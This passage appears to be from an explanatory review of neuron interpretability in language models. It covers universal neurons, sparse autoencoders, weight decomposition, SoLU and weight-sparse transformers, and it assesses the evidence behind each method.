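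These percentages do not measure how many neurons are monosemantic. Recurrence is good evidence that a neuron has a real role, because an arbitrary mixture of unrelated phrases is unlikely to form twice. But a neuron can have one clear meaning in one run while another run spreads the same feature over several neurons. The threshold is also arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, show how much it matters. They followed five runs of GPT-2 Small through training, using 5 million tokens of text:

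| Training steps | Universal with a threshold of 0.6 | With a threshold of 0.5 | With a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Most universal neurons appeared in the first quarter of training, and over 80 per cent of them were still universal at the next measurement. In the last two layers, more than 90 per cent were still universal.

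The researchers also set the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. Doing the same to non-universal neurons had little effect. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper describes the second group in one place as control neurons and in another as all non-universal neurons. A model is unlikely to lose about 95 per cent of its neurons and hardly change, so the control group was probably smaller. Much of the effect also came from the first layer, which GPT-2 needs for almost any text. A fairer control would match the two groups by layer and by the size of their weights, since universal neurons tend to have large ones.

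### Sparse autoencoders

If a model represents features as patterns over several neurons, researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find these patterns and study them instead of single neurons. An SAE learns to reproduce a model's activations through one large hidden layer in which only a few units can be active at once.

Suppose five neurons have activations (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) on "social security" and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) on another phrase. An SAE could learn a unit that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2), which is 1 on the first phrase and 0 on the second. When the unit is active, the SAE adds (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) to its reconstruction. A second unit could do the same for the other phrase. The two units are monosemantic, although neuron 1 responds to both phrases.

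Researchers have found that SAE units are easier to describe than neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had a language model write a description of each unit from examples across its whole range of activation. In a separate step, the same language model used the description to judge which texts activated the unit. The table gives the median accuracy, where guessing would score about 0.5:

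| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the largest SAE on the residual stream | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, counting only the 256 most active on each token | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Random descriptions scored 0.51 in the same kind of test, so the descriptions of Llama's neurons were almost useless. Both models are much larger than GPT-2 and have gated neurons, which may be harder to describe, so the gap could be smaller in Pythia or GPT-2. A unit that is easy to describe is also not necessarily one the model uses, as Heap and colleagues' random models showed.

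SAEs also never reconstruct activations exactly, and small errors can make the model's predictions much worse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a test in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million units. The modified model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation.

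The other drawback is feature splitting. Where a smaller SAE has one broad unit, a larger one may have several narrow ones. A unit for punctuation could become separate units for commas, full stops and question marks. In the extreme case, an SAE could have a unit for every text it was trained on. Researchers choose the number of units, so the features an SAE finds depend partly on that choice.

Paulo and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in Gemma. In their largest SAE, with 131,000 units, about 30 per cent of the units activated fewer than 200 times on 10 million tokens of web text, compared with about 10 per cent in an SAE with 16,000 units. They suggest that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data. Some of the difference is arithmetic, however, because if a similar number of units is active on each token, the average unit in an SAE eight times as large must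 be active about an eighth as often.

### Small circuits of polysemantic neurons

Neurons are hard to describe, even though about 200 of them can control verb agreement in Llama and circuits of neurons can be almost as small as circuits of SAE units. This is possible because a description has to fit everything that activates a neuron across a large body of text, while a circuit only has to work on the prompts the researcher chose.

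For example, if a researcher tested only prompts that end in "social security", the three "social security" neurons could form a small circuit with perfect faithfulness and completeness. Their responses to other phrases would not affect this result, because none of the prompts would contain those phrases. The same neurons could also belong to hundreds of other equally small circuits.

A small circuit therefore doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic, but it does let a researcher study one behaviour without first finding every feature in the model. Naming the neurons is harder, and so is changing the behaviour without affecting anything else. Ablating the three neurons would remove the model's response to "social security", but it could also damage its response to every other phrase that uses them.

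### Decomposing the weights

Neurons and SAE units both divide up a model's activations. A method that Braun and colleagues developed at Goodfire divides up the model's weights instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the matrix's input and adds to one direction in its output. The second matrix of an MLP block can already be written this way, with one subcomponent per neuron, but the method can use other directions. In the first matrix, a single subcomponent could read the pattern for "social security" and activate all three neurons together.

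The method looks for a set of pieces such that the model needs as few of them as possible on any one token. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces must also leave the prediction unchanged. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test, because their effects can cancel. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 5. Training therefore searches for the combinations whose removal changes the prediction most.

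Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and about 12,000 GELU neurons, similar in size to Pythia-70M. They found 9,972 subcomponents that the model uses, and it needs an average of 205 of them at each token position. Many responded to recognizable things, such as coordinating conjunctions or the word "it". When they allowed up to four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same, so the method seems to avoid feature splitting.

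The method does not avoid reconstruction error. Keeping only the subcomponents it marked as needed raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached a similar loss after about a tenth of its training. The subcomponents marked as unneeded were also not always safe to remove. Removing harmful combinations found by a short search changed the predictions moderately, but removing those found by a search eight times as long made the predictions unrecognizable. All these results come from the method's developers and concern a single language model.

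## Small models trained to have readable neurons

With sparse autoencoders and weight decomposition, researchers leave the model unchanged and look for units that are easier to interpret than its neurons. They can also change the model so that training favours neurons that each respond to one thing. This makes the neurons easier to read, but what researchers learn from them may not apply to ordinary models.

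### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of values in the middle of an MLP block. The softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, and SoLU multiplies each value by its share. With four neurons, it works like this:

| Before SoLU | After SoLU |
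|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.6, 0.04, 0.04, 0) |

A feature that has its own neuron passes through almost intact. A feature spread over two neurons loses nearly two thirds of its size, and it almost disappears when a third neuron is strongly active. This favors lining features up with individual neurons.

SoLU alone made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding layer normalization after it removed this loss. With both changes, models with 1 to 64 layers performed as well as ordinary models whose size was within about 5 per cent of theirs.

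To compare readability, the researchers took 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. They read each neuron's top examples for a minute or two without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. The researchers did not know why, but the larger model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognize.

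"Softmax Linear Units" found that SoLU helped most in early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress. The paper also describes separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, where a neuron's output weights show its whole effect on the logits, one neuron activated on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The neuron promoted tokens that mix upper and lower case seemingly at random, which is consistent with it being a base64 neuron.

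### Features pushed out of sight

The normalization step that restored performance also brought back features spread across several neurons. Leaving aside its learned weights, layer normalization subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both SoLU's input (1, 1, 0, 0) and its output (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature that SoLU has shrunk can therefore return at full strength, as long as no single neuron dominates the layer. Researchers who read the activations before normalization will see only values that look negligible.

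Elhage and colleagues looked for such features in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body. One of them judged whether each of about a thousand examples fitted this description. Among the weaker activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalization than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the models' performance also supports this result, since it fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when normalization could restore them.

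The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore hard to interpret. The test used only top examples, and SoLU changes which features can produce strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure for this reason. The same concern applies to Foote and colleagues' graphs, which came from the top examples of a SoLU model and may make its neurons look tidier than they are.

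### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with a few connections cannot read a feature spread over hundreds of coordinates, and spreading a feature over extra neurons uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere. They also set a mild limit on activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

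The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers, and learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens each, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they extracted a circuit as follows:

1. Give a switch to every node, meaning every neuron, every coordinate inside an attention head, and every point where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream.
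2. Fix each node that is switched off at its average activation over the training text.
3. Train the switches, but not the model's weights, to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.
5. Count the nonzero weights that connect these nodes.

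Training the switches produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient attribution did. The researchers used averages because patching between two matched prompts would miss nodes that behave the same on both, such as those that carry a variable name that both prompts share.

Circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted the training text about equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model had no good substitute for it.

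The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to opening quotation marks, one to double and the other to single. The block uses them to set two coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues also call neurons. The first coordinate is positive after either kind of mark, and the second is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first coordinate to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

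Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists in a more demanding test, predicting where the model would fail. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above the threshold for a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two lists. In 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, so it closes only one. They confirmed that the full model makes this mistake on long lists. They also made it close too many brackets after a short list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment above it. Someone who had seen only examples of the circuit working would have had little reason to try either input.

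These circuits are among the easiest to understand. The researchers chose three because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, several nodes often share a concept and also do other things. Even in the quotation-mark circuit, not every node has a single meaning across the training text. Using averages is also a lenient test. A stricter test would use resampling ablation outside the circuit and swap activations that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this stricter test.

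### What readability costs

Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes its predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, because those weights can be in more positions. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in training and in use. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered.

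### Neuron 2461, one weight at a time

Drori trained a sparse model on SimpleStories, a collection of short stories. About 98 per cent of the model's weights are zero, so a researcher can examine a neuron's input weights individually. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for neuron 2461 in layer 1 in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

They first looked at the highest and lowest values of the neuron before GELU, where its average is −2.0. The highest, between 3.5 and 3.9, came from verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". The lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, came mostly from "is" and "are". GELU turns −7 into practically zero and −2 into about −0.05, so the rest of the model receives nearly the same value for "is" as for an average word, even though the two lists suggest that the neuron distinguishes speech from states of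 being.

The researchers then set one input weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote short Python functions to describe where the weight matters, for instance "the token is a digit". To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

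Suppose the normal loss is 3.0000 and removing the weight raises it to 3.0010. If restoring the weight only where the function is true lowers the loss to 3.0001, the recovery is 0.9 of the increase. Restoring it only where the function is false should recover little. If that lowers the loss to 3.0009, the recovery is 0.1. The function's score is the smaller of the first recovery and one minus the second, which is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true of no more than half of all tokens.

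Neuron 2461 has 86 nonzero input weights. The 20 with the strongest effects fell into five groups:

| Weights | Where they matter | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Verbs of speech, such as "said" and "shouted" | Raise it |
| 3 | Mostly verbs of thought, such as "believed" and "understood" | Lower it |
| 1 | "would" and "could" | Lowers it |
| 7 | Commas and full stops | Lower it |
| 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action | Not stated |

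The first group confirms what the top examples suggest. The neuron is inactive on "believed", as it is on most words, but the weights in the second group indicate that the model is suppressing it there, which activations alone could not show. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that the model represents verbs of thought and speech in similar ways, so the neuron needs these weights to distinguish them. Removing all three weights and checking whether the neuron then activates on "believed" would test this directly.

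The weights explain the low values on "is" and "are" less well, since none of the five groups is about these words. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that the punctuation weights are responsible, because "is" and "are" often come a word or two after a comma or full stop in these stories, but they did not test this. Their method could also easily miss the weights responsible. If a weight lowers the neuron from −5 to −7 on "is", removing it changes almost nothing after GELU, so the method would detect no effect on the prediction.

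Several of the labels are also uncertain. The function for "would" and "could" scored only 0.27, and the other 66 weights had effects too small to measure. The "as" weight had a recovery of 1.22, which means the model did slightly better with the weight restored only on those tokens than with it restored everywhere. The researchers warn that values above 1 can come from numerical noise when a weight's total effect is very small.

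They ran the same test on samples of weights from four models. The table gives the percentage that counted as interpretable:

| Model | On the text used to write the function | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
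| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models have the same architecture, so their scores of 9.6 and 1.5 per cent are the fairest to compare. The comparison still favours sparse models, because a weight that shares its neuron with hundreds of others is less likely to have a distinct function. The low score for Pythia-70M therefore does not mean that its neurons are unreadable. A high score shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

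### A testbed for other methods

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons but kept the weights dense. They trained their main model, which has five layers, on TinyStories (children's stories written by GPT-4). Each layer has 8,192 ReLU neurons, 32 times the width of the residual stream. At each token, the layer keeps only the eight highest activations and sets the rest to zero. Every thousand training steps, the researchers gave new random weights to neurons that almost never activated. Unlike SoLU, this design leaves no weak activations for a later step to enlarge, although a feature could still be spread over the eight active neurons.

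To check whether the neurons were readable, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 randomly chosen neurons based on their top examples. GPT-4o-mini then used each description to decide which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 8,192 | 0.667 |
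| Dense, similar loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

Most of the gain comes from sparsity, since the dense model with the same number of neurons scored much lower. But the test favours strong activations, because the researchers sampled activating texts in proportion to activation strength. They also read examples for 20 random neurons at several levels of activation and gave each neuron a specific label. Some labels fit only the upper levels. For example, they labelled neuron 3501 in layer 3 as responding to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At about half its peak, it mostly activates on the "a" that introduces the surprising thing, and at a tenth of its peak, it often activates on words such as "it" and "that" in text with no surprise.

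The table also shows that the readable model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense model with a similar loss. The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and limits and fitted a formula to their losses. According to the formula, a layer needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when the number of active neurons falls from 64 to 8. They see this as a route to larger readable models, but all 35 models were trained on children's stories.

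For one circuit, they used the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", after which the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. They ranked neurons by the effect of ablating them, then searched for a small set that preserved the prediction with all other neurons set to zero. Keeping only eleven neurons preserved 96 per cent of the original probability, while removing those eleven left 20 per cent of it. Removing eleven random neurons had almost no effect. Some of the circuit's first-layer neurons respond to "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers track the character's name and hunger, and neurons in the last three layers promote verbs and "eat" itself.

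To check the hunger neuron's label, the researchers set its activation to a large negative value. "Eat" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This supports the label, but a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative in normal use, so setting it to zero would be a cleaner test.

Circuits for 15 other prompts were similar in size, with a median of 12 neurons. Some omitted much of what supported the prediction. For example, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but "mirror" kept 91 per cent of its probability when they were removed. Even in this model, many neurons can support the same prediction. The researchers also used the same single prompt to find and score each circuit, so the results do not show whether the neurons play the same part in other sentences.

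Because each layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors, researchers can also use the model to test methods meant to recover such vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, with the same number of units as the layer has neurons. It reconstructed the output with an error of about 4 per cent, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and the closest unit was only 0.465, even though these conditions are unusually favourable for an autoencoder. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder's units match the model's own. A transcoder, which predicts a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, reached a similarity of 0.709.

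### Do the findings apply to ordinary models?

A sparse model, with most of its weights or activations set to zero, might solve a task differently from a dense one. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that both kinds learn similar circuits, and they offer some evidence. The same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random seeds. This is weak support, since some tokens are hard for any model. The mistake on long nested lists is stronger evidence, because the researchers predicted it from the sparse circuit and dense models of similar ability made it too.

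They also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP block, a "bridge" translates activations between the two models in both directions. Training rewarded runs that began in one model, switched to the other through a bridge and still gave the dense model's predictions. They then gave the sparse model a string with a double quotation mark, changed the coordinate for the type of mark to "single", and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

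These experiments show that the dense model contains a direction for the type of quotation mark and uses it, but not that it computes that direction in the same steps as the sparse model. The sparse model was also trained to match the dense one, so some of the resemblance comes from training. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse and compressed a readable layer into an ordinary one. They trained a dense MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer with 8,192. Each sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including words for parts of the body after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". We would expect this if ordinary neurons are polysemantic because of superposition. But the researchers gave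 the dense block a sparse layer to imitate, so the experiment cannot show that a model trained directly on text is also a compressed version of a sparse one.

They also report that sparse neurons which often activate together end up in overlapping groups of dense neurons. This seems to contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who expect superposition to be rarer for features that occur together, but the evidence is not conclusive. The measure compares the average dense activations when each sparse neuron is active, and two sparse neurons that activate on the same tokens will have similar averages however the dense block stores them.

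Gao and colleagues do not expect to read the largest models this way, because it would take too much computation. They propose building readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, to learn which circuits to look for in other models. For larger models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of texts, such as requests that the model should refuse.
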